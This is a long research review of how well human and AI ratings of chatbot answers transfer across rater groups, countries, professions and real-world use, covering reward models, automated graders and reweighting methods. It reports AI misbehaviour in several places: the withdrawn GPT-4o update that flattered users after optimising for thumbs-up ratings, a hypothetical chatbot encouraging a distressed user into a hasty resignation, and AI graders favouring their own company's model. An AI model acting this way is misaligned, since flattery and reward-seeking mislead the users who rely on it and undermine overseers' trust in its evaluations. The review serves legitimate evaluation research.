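One possible explanation is that the measure favours reward models that score answers about equally. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. A reward model that scores both answers equally comes out at 50 to 50, which is a close match. One that strongly favours the majority's answer might come out at 95 to 5, which is a poor match, even though only this second model would push a chatbot towards the majority's view. If some groups are more evenly divided than others, reward models that score answers equally will match those groups best without favouring any group's views.

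Elle also tried instructing the reward models to represent a particular group, but this hardly helped. Most of her data date from 2024. She compared the reward models with the public, not with the raters whose ratings trained them, so her results can't show whether any bias came from those raters.

### Did raters teach chatbots to say "delve"?

Readers noticed early on that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Since AI companies often hire raters in Africa and Asia, some commentators guessed that these words were more common in the English spoken there. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this idea in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

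Researchers had two versions of a Llama model, one from before and one from after training on human preferences, continue thousands of medical abstracts. The earlier version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the later version used it 51.4 times. The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same subject at nearly the same length, but one contained many of the words that had become more common after training and the other contained few. They asked 400 people from countries where English is widely used, such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, which version they preferred. After careless responses were removed, 52.4% of choices favoured the abstract with more of these words.

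In the formula that reward models use, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference of only about 0.1 points, too small for a reader to notice in a single comparison. But training applies this small reward across a huge number of answers, so the words could become much more common if nothing offsets it. The experiment makes it plausible that raters contributed to models' frequent use of these words, although the abstracts may also have differed in ways besides vocabulary. However, only 46.6% of choices favoured the wordier abstract when it contained "nuanced", which doesn't fit this explanation well. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out too much.

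The experiment doesn't show that Kenyan or Nigerian English was responsible, because nobody from Britain or the United States rated the same pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and many of the overused words were already becoming more popular. Or people skimming an unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality wherever they live, in which case raters from London would have produced the same chatbot.

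### Age and country in the newest studies

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the largest recent comparison, found that chatbot rankings differed more between age groups than between ethnic or political groups. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each talked to two unnamed chatbots at once and chose the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth.

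A shift of one or two places may mean very little, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. The analysis also adds up separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference held only by, for example, young Black conservatives. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) gives a reason to look for such combinations: people with several marginalised identities can have experiences that people with only one of them do not.

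National differences are harder to measure because researchers often have only a few raters per country. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked five people in each of 12 countries whether AI systems in short scenarios showed faults such as stereotyping or flattering a user's delusions. The majority verdict was the same in every country on only one of the 11 questions compared. On at least four, most raters in some countries said the fault was present, while most in others said it was absent.

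Five people are too few to represent a country. Suppose people everywhere split 60 to 40 in favour of "yes". A panel of five would still have a "no" majority 32% of the time, and all 12 panels would agree only about 1% of the time. Panels could therefore easily disagree even if the populations they came from were identical. The panels also judged different material, because an AI model had rewritten each scenario with local details. The Philippine version of one question, for example, involved *usog*, a folk belief about illness. A difference between two countries might therefore come from the people or from the scenario they read.

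Raters who share a culture also disagree about what it requires. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), people in five Arab regions rated how culturally appropriate chatbot answers were, and their agreement was moderate (ICC = 0.58). They disagreed most often because they differed over whether an appropriate answer should take an explicitly Arab-Islamic position or give an even-handed account, not because they were careless. A company that hired more Arab raters would measure that division more precisely, but it would still have to decide which kind of answer to give.

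### Which verdicts hold across populations

People from different places seem to want many of the same things from a chatbot. In a survey before the PRISM conversations, participants gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, and their answers varied little. They were far more divided about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and answers across the whole scale. This is evidence of shared priorities, but people who value factual accuracy can still disagree about which claims are accurate.

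Comparisons between whole models also seem to hold fairly well. In Petrova and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and on each of the four more specific qualities participants judged. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested a chatbot for children with raters from four countries. Raters within a country often disagreed about particular answers, but their combined verdicts favoured the new chatbot over a general-purpose one in all four countries. The developers had adapted its answers to each country, so each country's raters judged a somewhat different version.

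People disagree more about religion, tradition and stereotypes. In Ayad and colleagues' study, raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere, while raters in all 12 countries were lenient about the scenarios involving delusions. The panels were so small that these patterns need checking before they can be treated as national differences.

Everyday conversations provide little evidence about whether safety ratings from one population hold for another. Participants in Petrova and colleagues' study called 65% of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% a tie overall. Most had asked for information about subjects such as health, sport or cooking, and few of these conversations would have given either chatbot a chance to do something dangerous. The ties therefore don't show that people of different ages or backgrounds would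 agree about a chatbot that behaved dangerously.

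## Do ratings made in testing hold where the system is used?

A person can approve of a chatbot's answer in a test and regret following the same answer at home. Their standards may be the same both times, but the test leaves out most of the circumstances of real use.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot late at night that her manager humiliated her in a meeting and that she wants to resign. The chatbot replies that she deserves respect and should trust her instincts. A rater who sees only this exchange may reasonably find the reply kind and score it highly. The rater cannot see:

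- **Her history.** She has asked the same question every night for three weeks, and the chatbot has encouraged her a little more each time.
- **Later turns.** Two messages later, the chatbot drafts a furious resignation letter.
- **What she does next.** She sends the letter at one in the morning.
- **Local services and law.** In many countries, people who resign can lose some or all of their unemployment benefit. A free advice service near her could have explained this.

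A company can fill some of these gaps by showing raters whole conversations, as researchers did when testing VERA-MH, and by hiring raters who know the local law. But it can't show raters what the user will do next.

Whole conversations matter partly because small risks add up. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake, a rater who judges single replies will approve 98% of them, yet about a third of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one mistake. The mistakes probably cluster, since a chatbot that has endorsed a bad plan once is likely to build on it.

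### How users' ratings helped to make GPT-4o a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations also made the flattery worse, which a rater who saw only one answer to a stranger would have missed.

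Staff had discussed the risk of flattery before the release, but none of the release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Those deciding on the release therefore had to weigh the trial users' approval against some expert testers' feeling that the model was slightly off, and they gave more weight to the users' approval.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, then counted thumbs-ups as a sign of success. The woman who wants to resign might well give one to the reply that urges her on, and she is unlikely to change it when she regrets the letter. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the fault arose because it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions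 with ChatGPT change over time.

Small trials also miss rare harms. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that seriously affected one user in 10,000 would have affected 50,000 people. A trial with 5,000 users would have had a 61% chance of including none of the affected users.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

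User feedback after the release helped expose a fault that the trial users' feedback had not. Before the release, the expert testers' unease was the better warning, and OpenAI calls its decision to go ahead "the wrong call". But OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, so we cannot tell how much weight such unease deserves. A company that blocked every update its testers found slightly odd might lose improvements that users would value.

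OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and to invite volunteers to try some updates early. One of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A rating can therefore become outdated when people begin to use the system for something else, even if the model, the rater and the answer stay the same.

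### Good medical answers that did not help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether answers that look good on their own help the people who use them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

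The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in Britain to play the patient in one or two scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage for people assigned a chatbot.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
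| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 91–99% |
| The model talks with a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from participants leaving out information that a doctor would have asked for. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

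The second drop was larger. The chatbots suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. A rater who credits any chatbot answer that includes the right condition would miss this, because the rater already knows which suggestion is right.

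People without a chatbot were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the others did. The groups did not differ significantly on the more important question of what to do. Participants with a chatbot chose the best course of action less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone chose it 56.3% of the time.

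Doctors who read the conversations could have caught some of the faults. One chatbot recommended part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, which is an obvious mistake to anyone who knows the user is in Britain. Other faults appear only when a rater compares conversations. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But to predict the participants' results, even a doctor who read every conversation would have had to guess which suggestions a participant would believe.

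Two tests without human participants were poor predictors of how well people did when using the models. The models usually passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also had AI models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and the scenarios that were easy for them were not the ones that were easy for people. This is a reason to be cautious about VERA-MH, which also uses AI-played users, although it measures the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's understanding.

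The trial has two main weaknesses. First, the participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would, though a worried patient might also think less clearly. Second, the models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the size of the gap could be quite different now, and we can't tell from exam scores alone whether it has closed.

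### When an AI model applies the experts' standards

People can read only a tiny share of what a chatbot writes, so companies use automated graders to apply experts' standards to the rest. Both the experts and the graders can make errors. Suppose dietitians pick the answer that would help the user in 80% of comparisons, and a grader agrees with the dietitians in 80%. If their errors are independent, the grader picks the helpful answer in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons.

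*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared an early grader, GPT-4, with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert chose between two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their own field. Ten people without the relevant training did the same for each field.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
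|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed more with lay users than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers had trained such models mostly on lay users' preferences. GPT-4 and the lay users may instead have relied on the same easy cue. GPT-4 often treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers that a client could absorb. GPT-4 also overlooked dangers that the experts pointed out. For example, one psychologist condemned an answer that told people what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms.

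These percentages are imprecise because each field had only 25 questions. One question is worth 4 percentage points, so the whole benefit of telling GPT-4 to act as an expert may be one question per field. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

Newer graders can still be more lenient than experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. A careful chatbot should notice the gap, ask a question or qualify its advice. Two independent clinicians and four AI models judged whether 50 of the resulting answers did so, without knowing which model had written them.

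| Who judged | Answers that handled the gap properly |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

A company that used GPT-5.5 as its grader would see 16% of answers fail, while the stricter clinician would fail 48%. But whether the graders are too lenient depends on which clinician is right. All four graders were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians agreed moderately with each other (kappa = 0.47).

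Combining the four AI graders did not solve the problem. Requiring all four to approve an answer gave about the same agreement with the stricter clinician as using Grok alone (kappas of 0.56 and 0.55). All four approved 31 of the answers, but this clinician rejected about a quarter of those. AI models can miss the same errors, just as experts who trained together can.

The choice of grader can also change which chatbot looks safest. In the full set of 200 answers, GPT-5.5 gave a failing grade to 14% of its own answers, while the other three graders failed 30% of them on average. Part of the difference is because GPT-5.5 graded every model's answers leniently, but Afrasyab also found signs that graders tended to favour answers from their own company's model.

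Some of this disagreement comes from the test itself. The 50 answers responded to only 33 different prompts, and the deletion had cut off 24 of those mid-word. Fourteen prompts still contained enough information to be answered. The gap between graders and clinicians was wider on the answers where medical information was really missing, so the faulty prompts probably don't explain the leniency.

Graders seem to do better in Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues' *AI Judges in Design* (2026), a study of early product sketches. The researchers gave AI models written descriptions of nine sketches, along with scores two experts had agreed on, then had the models score other sketches from 1 to 6. In scoring the creativity of about 875 milk frother designs, OpenAI's o3 model agreed with one expert as well as the other expert did, with a kappa of 0.24 in the first run. Its scores differed from that expert's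 by 1.08 points on average, compared with 1.26 between the two experts.

Matching the experts is a low standard when they hardly agree with each other. Measuring the average gap in points can also make a grader that stays near the middle of the scale look better than it is. If two experts used all six scores equally often and at random, their scores would differ by 1.94 points on average. A grader that ignored the sketches and always gave a 3 would differ from either expert by only 1.5 points on average.

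The graders did worst on usefulness, the quality on which the experts agreed most. This is partly because Edwards and colleagues measured success relative to the experts' agreement with each other, so the graders had to meet a higher standard on usefulness. But a company would most want graders to follow experts where the experts share a standard, and on usefulness they didn't. Results also depended on which expert the graders were compared with. In a second set of sketches, showing smartphone holders, o3 passed an average of 8.3 out of nine statistical checks on uniqueness when compared with one expert and 3.3 when compared with another.

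### Reward models on prompts that nobody rated

An automated grader usually has written instructions that people can read and correct. A reward model learns only from verdicts, and it can reproduce them for the wrong reasons. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of the comparisons in a company's training data. A reward model that has learned only to pick the longer answer will be right 80% of the time on similar prompts. If the company then uses it for legal questions where the shorter answer is better in 60% of comparisons, it will be right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

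The reward model's accuracy can fall even when the prompts stay the same. As training proceeds, the chatbot writes answers unlike any that raters saw, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores too highly. New kinds of answer can also make human judgements less reliable. For example, the three psychiatrists' agreement varied depending on which model had written the answers.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar material. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. Another reward model, which scored the steps in solutions to maths problems, still worked fairly well in physics and chemistry but much less well in psychology and history.

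Reward models can also lose accuracy when they are tested on a different set of ratings with the same stated purpose. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one of three collections of helpfulness ratings and tested them on the other two, then did the same with three collections on harmlessness. Most of the reward models learned from labels produced by a weaker AI model. With the standard training method, the models trained on those labels fell about 1 percentage point short of the best achievable accuracy on the collection they came from, and 6.4 points short on the others. The weaker model's labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, since the other 5.2 remained even with the original labels.

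The collections differ in prompts, answers, labelling rules and raters, so Le and colleagues can't say which difference matters most. A reward model can also lose points without making an error. If one group of raters thinks a helpful answer is brief and another thinks it is thorough, a model that accurately predicts the first group's ratings will score badly on the second's.

For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Most of the purpose-built reward models they tested picked the better answer in 63% to 78% of pairs, while the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 87%. They conclude that general preferences "hardly transfer to the legal domain".

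Their own figures suggest a milder conclusion. The purpose-built reward models are small, so it is fairer to compare them with general models of the same family and size.

| Family | General model | Reward model trained on general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 67.0–70.9% |

Training on general preferences seems to have helped slightly with legal answers, or at least done little harm. Much of Claude's lead probably comes from being a larger and newer model. Specialising in law did not guarantee good judgement, as the legal model LegalOne-8B scored 83.5% on legal knowledge but only 54.8% on legal writing, little better than guessing.

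Reference answers made a larger difference. When Huang and colleagues provided one for each question, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, and GPT-5.2's from 81% to 89%. But people using a chatbot outside testing rarely have the right answer to compare against. The benchmark also has fewer ambiguous cases than real use, because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in score and dropped those where a human annotator disagreed with the automatic scoring.

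A user's wishes can change which answer is better, even within a familiar subject. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with four answers in different styles and prompts that each specify one style. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the Qwen reward model in the table above, scored the answer that fitted the prompt higher in 70% of pairs, so it would often reward a chatbot for ignoring what the user asked for.

Expert verdicts can extend to new items in the same field. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' own ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. On unseen pairs, the models correctly predicted which item a scientist would rate higher 62% to 69% of the time in biology and 62% to 67% in the social sciences, about 14 percentage points better than the strongest alternatives on average. They were also more accurate than one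 conference reviewer is at predicting which of two papers another reviewer will prefer, though this comparison is loose because the reviewers were different people judging different material.

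## How can transfer be tested, and what helps where it fails?

Suppose an AI system writes nurses' end-of-shift handover notes, and ten nurses score 50 of them from 1 to 5. The scores show how closely the nurses agree, but not whether doctors, who also rely on the notes, would score them the same way. To find out, researchers have to ask doctors to score the same notes, then separate differences between the two professions from ordinary differences between individuals.

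### Splitting up the disagreement

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is one way to do this. Classical test theory treats all the error in a score as a single quantity, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Generalizability theory divides the variance of the scores into parts with different causes. The table gives invented figures for an example in which every nurse and doctor scored every note.

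| Source of variance | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Note | Everyone finds some notes better than others | 0.50 |
| Profession | One profession is stricter about every note | 0.05 |
| Rater | One person is stricter than their colleagues about every note | 0.10 |
| Note × profession | Nurses and doctors disagree about which notes are better | 0.20 |
| Note × rater, plus chance | One person disagrees with their colleagues about which notes are better, or would score a note differently tomorrow | 0.60 |

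The interaction between note and profession measures how far judgements fail to transfer. If it were zero, large panels of nurses and doctors would rank the notes in the same order. If one profession is stricter than the other, that matters only when the company has a pass mark.

Strictness doesn't affect the order of the notes as long as each rater scores all of them. The average of ten nurses' scores therefore has a variance across notes of 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.60/10 = 0.76. The average of another ten nurses would share 0.70 of that 0.76, so the two panels' averages would correlate at 0.70/0.76 = 0.92. The average of ten doctors would share only 0.50, so it would correlate with the nurses' average at 0.50/0.76 = 0.66. Even with unlimited nurses and doctors, that correlation would rise only to 0.50/0.70 = 0.71.

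*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI systems scored by automated graders. If a grader is biased towards one system, testing on more questions doesn't remove the bias, but adding other graders can. Similarly, a company can't learn which of two note-writing systems doctors prefer by having its nurses read more notes.

The last row of the table mixes personal standards with chance. Separating the two requires some raters to score the same notes more than once, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs of each combination of system, question and grader.

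### Raters in three cities

*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) reports a test of this kind on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos with the same form. The researchers calculated kappa for agreement within each city, then a version of kappa that compares only raters from different cities.

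Disagreement among raters within a city also lowers the agreement between cities. To correct for this, the researchers divided the agreement between the two cities by the square root of the product of the agreement within each. The result estimates how closely the two cities' averages would correlate if each had unlimited raters. The same correction would give 0.71 for the nurses and doctors above.

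| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Judgements of sadness transferred well between the cities. Agreement about awe was low between cities mostly because it was low within each city. Contentment supports the sceptic's concern, because raters in each city shared a standard that raters in the other city did not use.

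It is less clear whether people in the city generally shared this standard. Kuala Lumpur's raters also agreed with each other far more about contemplation than raters elsewhere did (0.75, compared with 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.12 in Budapest). People in Kuala Lumpur may see these emotions differently, or this group of workers may have picked up a shared habit. Wong and colleagues warn that unusually high agreement can be a sign of collusion or of instructions that oversimplify the task. A second, separate group of raters from Kuala Lumpur would help show which explanation is right.

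### A study that would isolate shared work

To find out whether shared experience produces agreement, researchers would have to vary experience and calibration separately. They could recruit 80 nurses from several hospitals and 80 people with similar education who have never worked in health care. They would then randomly assign half of each group to calibration, and the other half would spend the same time reading the instructions alone.

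All 160 participants would score the same 100 handover notes on the same form. A few notes would contain planted errors, such as a missing allergy, and everyone would score 20 notes twice. The nurses and the outsiders would have separate calibration sessions, with the same trainer and examples, so that the outsiders couldn't defer to the nurses.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Without calibration, nurses agree with each other but not with outsiders. Calibration closes the gap. | Outsiders can learn the nurses' standard quickly |
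| The gap survives calibration, and nurses find more of the planted errors | Nursing experience reveals faults that outsiders miss |
| The gap survives calibration, but both groups find the planted errors | The groups give different weight to the same faults |
| Nurses agree only with nurses from their own hospital | The standard belongs to the workplace, not the profession |
| After calibration, nurses and outsiders agree with each other but not with uncalibrated nurses | Calibration has replaced the nurses' standard with the trainer's |

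More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, calibration might halve a gap, and missed errors might account for part of the rest.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a career in nursing, so the nurses in the study may differ from the outsiders in age, income or temperament as well as experience. Researchers could partly solve this problem by asking student nurses to score notes before and after their first year on the wards, and asking students of another subject to do the same. If only the student nurses' verdicts moved towards those of experienced nurses, their training and work would be the most likely cause.

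The figures of 80 raters and 100 notes are guesses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies the factors that will vary in real use. Researchers can use the pilot to estimate how much each factor contributes to the variance, then calculate how precise a larger study would be with different numbers of raters and items. In the paper's applications, which used AI models as raters, the choice of rater was most often the largest source of variance.

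### Averaging more raters of the same kind

If verdicts fail to transfer because individual raters are erratic, averaging is a simple and effective remedy. The Spearman-Brown formula, from 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single one:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

When three psychiatrists scored how practical a chatbot's suggested next steps were, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores (ICC) was 0.269. The average of all three therefore has a reliability of 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525. Averaging the scores of ten psychiatrists would raise it to 0.79, and eleven would raise it to 0.80.

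The formula works well when the raters are interchangeable. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) had two sets of online workers rate the similarity of 353 pairs of words. The agreement between single ratings was 0.574, from which the formula predicts 0.946 for averages of 13 ratings. The agreement between the two sets' averages was 0.940. Wong and Paritosh want researchers to report both the agreement between single ratings, which describes the rating process, and the agreement between averages, which describes the data that people use.

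But the formula applies only if the added raters are like the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to a mixed panel of AI graders and treats the result as an upper limit, because differences between kinds of grader don't average out. The average of eleven psychiatrists' ratings is therefore a reliable measure of what psychiatrists think, but not of what patients think.

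The judgements of contentment show how wide this gap can be. If we treat kappa as an ICC, an average of eleven raters would have a reliability of 0.90 in Mexico City and 0.95 in Kuala Lumpur. Both values are excellent by the usual standards, yet the two cities' averages would be almost unrelated.

### Reweighting the raters

A company whose raters don't resemble its users can sometimes correct for the difference afterwards. Suppose group A approves 80% of a chatbot's answers and group B approves 40%. If 90% of the raters belong to A, the company will report an approval rate of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If its users are half A and half B, it can weight the two groups equally to get the users' approval rate, which is 60%.

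The correction weights each rating by its group's share of the users divided by that group's share of the raters. Each rating from A counts as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each rating from B counts as 0.5/0.1 = 5. If 100 raters judge one answer each, A's 72 approvals count as 40 and B's 4 approvals count as 20, which gives 60% approval. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) copies ratings in proportion to the same weights, so that developers can train on a dataset with the right balance. Petrova and colleagues adjusted their chatbot comparisons to census figures.

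The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because ten people from B now account for half of it. Its margin of error is about 16 percentage points; it would have been 9 if the company had recruited 50 people from each group. If the company had recruited nobody from B, weighting could not have corrected the figure.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show when a correction like this is justified. In their example, researchers in Los Angeles measure a treatment's effect on each age group and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older. They can weight each age group's result by its share of New York's population, provided people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Similarly, the chatbot correction requires raters from B to approve answers at the same rate as users from B. That could easily be false if the raters are freelancers who read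 chatbot answers all day.

The correction can also fail when the groups are only a proxy for what affects approval. Suppose group A has university degrees and group B doesn't, but approval depends on age. Young people approve 90% of answers and older people 30%. Five-sixths of the raters with degrees are young, so they approve 80%, while one-sixth of those without degrees are young, so they approve 40%. Now suppose that only a third of the users are young, whether or not they have degrees. The users would approve 50% of answers, but reweighting by degree would still give 60%.

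The company could detect this mistake from the ratings only if it had recorded ages. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can fit two accounts of what causes what, and that each account calls for a different correction. They also say that researchers prefer listing what might go wrong to stating what they assume. A company could test its assumption by asking a sample of users to rate some of the same answers and comparing the result with its corrected figure.

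Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, psychological and behavioural traits only weakly predicted how inconsistent they would be, so a company can't remove inconsistency by weighting or screening raters on those traits.

### Keeping the disagreement, or choosing a jury

Even a correct approval rate of 60% does not show the difference between A and B. A company can keep more of this information by training a model to predict the whole distribution of verdicts instead of only the majority verdict. In the study of American and German raters, a model trained on every individual rating produced less toxic answers than one trained on majority votes, which is some evidence that this matters.

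However, the company can't decide what to do from a distribution alone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of users and the other by 49%. If the system always gives the more popular answer, 49% of users never get the one they prefer. If it gives each answer in proportion to its support, every user gets the answer they like less about half the time.

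A distribution of ratings also shows how many raters object, but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) is designed to address this. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system fills the seats at random from matching raters. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the predictions, repeats this with 100 juries, and uses the median result.

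Researchers trained a model to predict individual people's ratings, using 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions were wrong by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made one prediction for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

A version that used only raters' group memberships was wrong by 0.81 points, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Most of it came from what the system had learned about individual raters. Likewise, a company that knows only that a rater is a nurse may know little about how she will judge a particular note.

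Gordon's team also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. The 16 juries the team analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data, and changed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Changes were more common for comments the raters had disagreed about. This doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because nobody asked the communities. The team also compared the juries' decisions with those of the standard model, rather than with those of the jury system using the original mix of raters, so some decisions may have changed because the two models make different errors.

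Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose a racist jury, or use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They want companies to publish the composition of their juries so others can challenge it. The jurors are also only predictions, so a simulated doctor can't ask why a note leaves out a patient's pain or be persuaded by a nurse's answer. In Coyne's terms, such a jury is easier to defend as evidence of what people think than as an authority.

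### A reward model for each person or group

If people simply want different things, a company can stop looking for one verdict that suits everybody. Barreto and colleagues train a reward model that scores an answer on a set of features and adds the scores up with weights that belong to one person:

reward for this person = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The model learns the features from all the raters together. A new user then compares a few pairs of answers, and the model adjusts only that user's weights. After ten comparisons, it predicted about 70% of a new user's choices, while two general-purpose AI models given the same examples did no better than chance.

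These artificial users chose answers by adding up positive or negative scores for 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, so their preferences had almost exactly the form that the model was built to learn. Another test used existing reward models in place of people, and the method did as well as or better than simpler ones in most cases.

Results with real preferences are more modest. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) had AI models predict individual raters' verdicts from examples of those raters' earlier behaviour. For helpfulness, the predictions were right 52.7% of the time, compared with 46.4% for always guessing a rater's most common verdict. For harmlessness, they were right 49.0% of the time, slightly less often than the same guessing method (50.2%).

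Part of the difficulty is that people share many of their preferences. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models chose the answer that suited a particular user 70% to 75% of the time without knowing anything about the user. Simply adding the user's profile did not close the remaining gap. Predicting a user's preferences more accurately may not produce a much better assistant. *PEBS* (2026) cites research in which the rank correlation between the accuracy of a personalised reward model and the accuracy of the resulting system was only 0.08 to 0.31.

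Barreto's team also argues mathematically for recruiting more raters over collecting more ratings from each. With a fixed set of raters, their upper bound on the error never reaches zero, however many examples each rater supplies, but it falls towards zero as the number of raters grows. For a fixed total of ratings, the bound is lowest when each rating comes from a newly drawn person. This may be impractical, but it is a reason not to let about 20 people supply most of the data, as happened with Anthropic's early assistant.

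A compromise is to train one reward model for each group of people with similar preferences. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with several reward models and assign each user to the one that best explains their verdicts. They then retrain each model, mainly on its own users' verdicts, and repeat the process. Grouping users makes better use of sparse data, and the developer has a few systems to test for safety instead of thousands. In tests with simulated robots and users, this method outperformed both a single shared system and individual ones when feedback was sparse and noisy.

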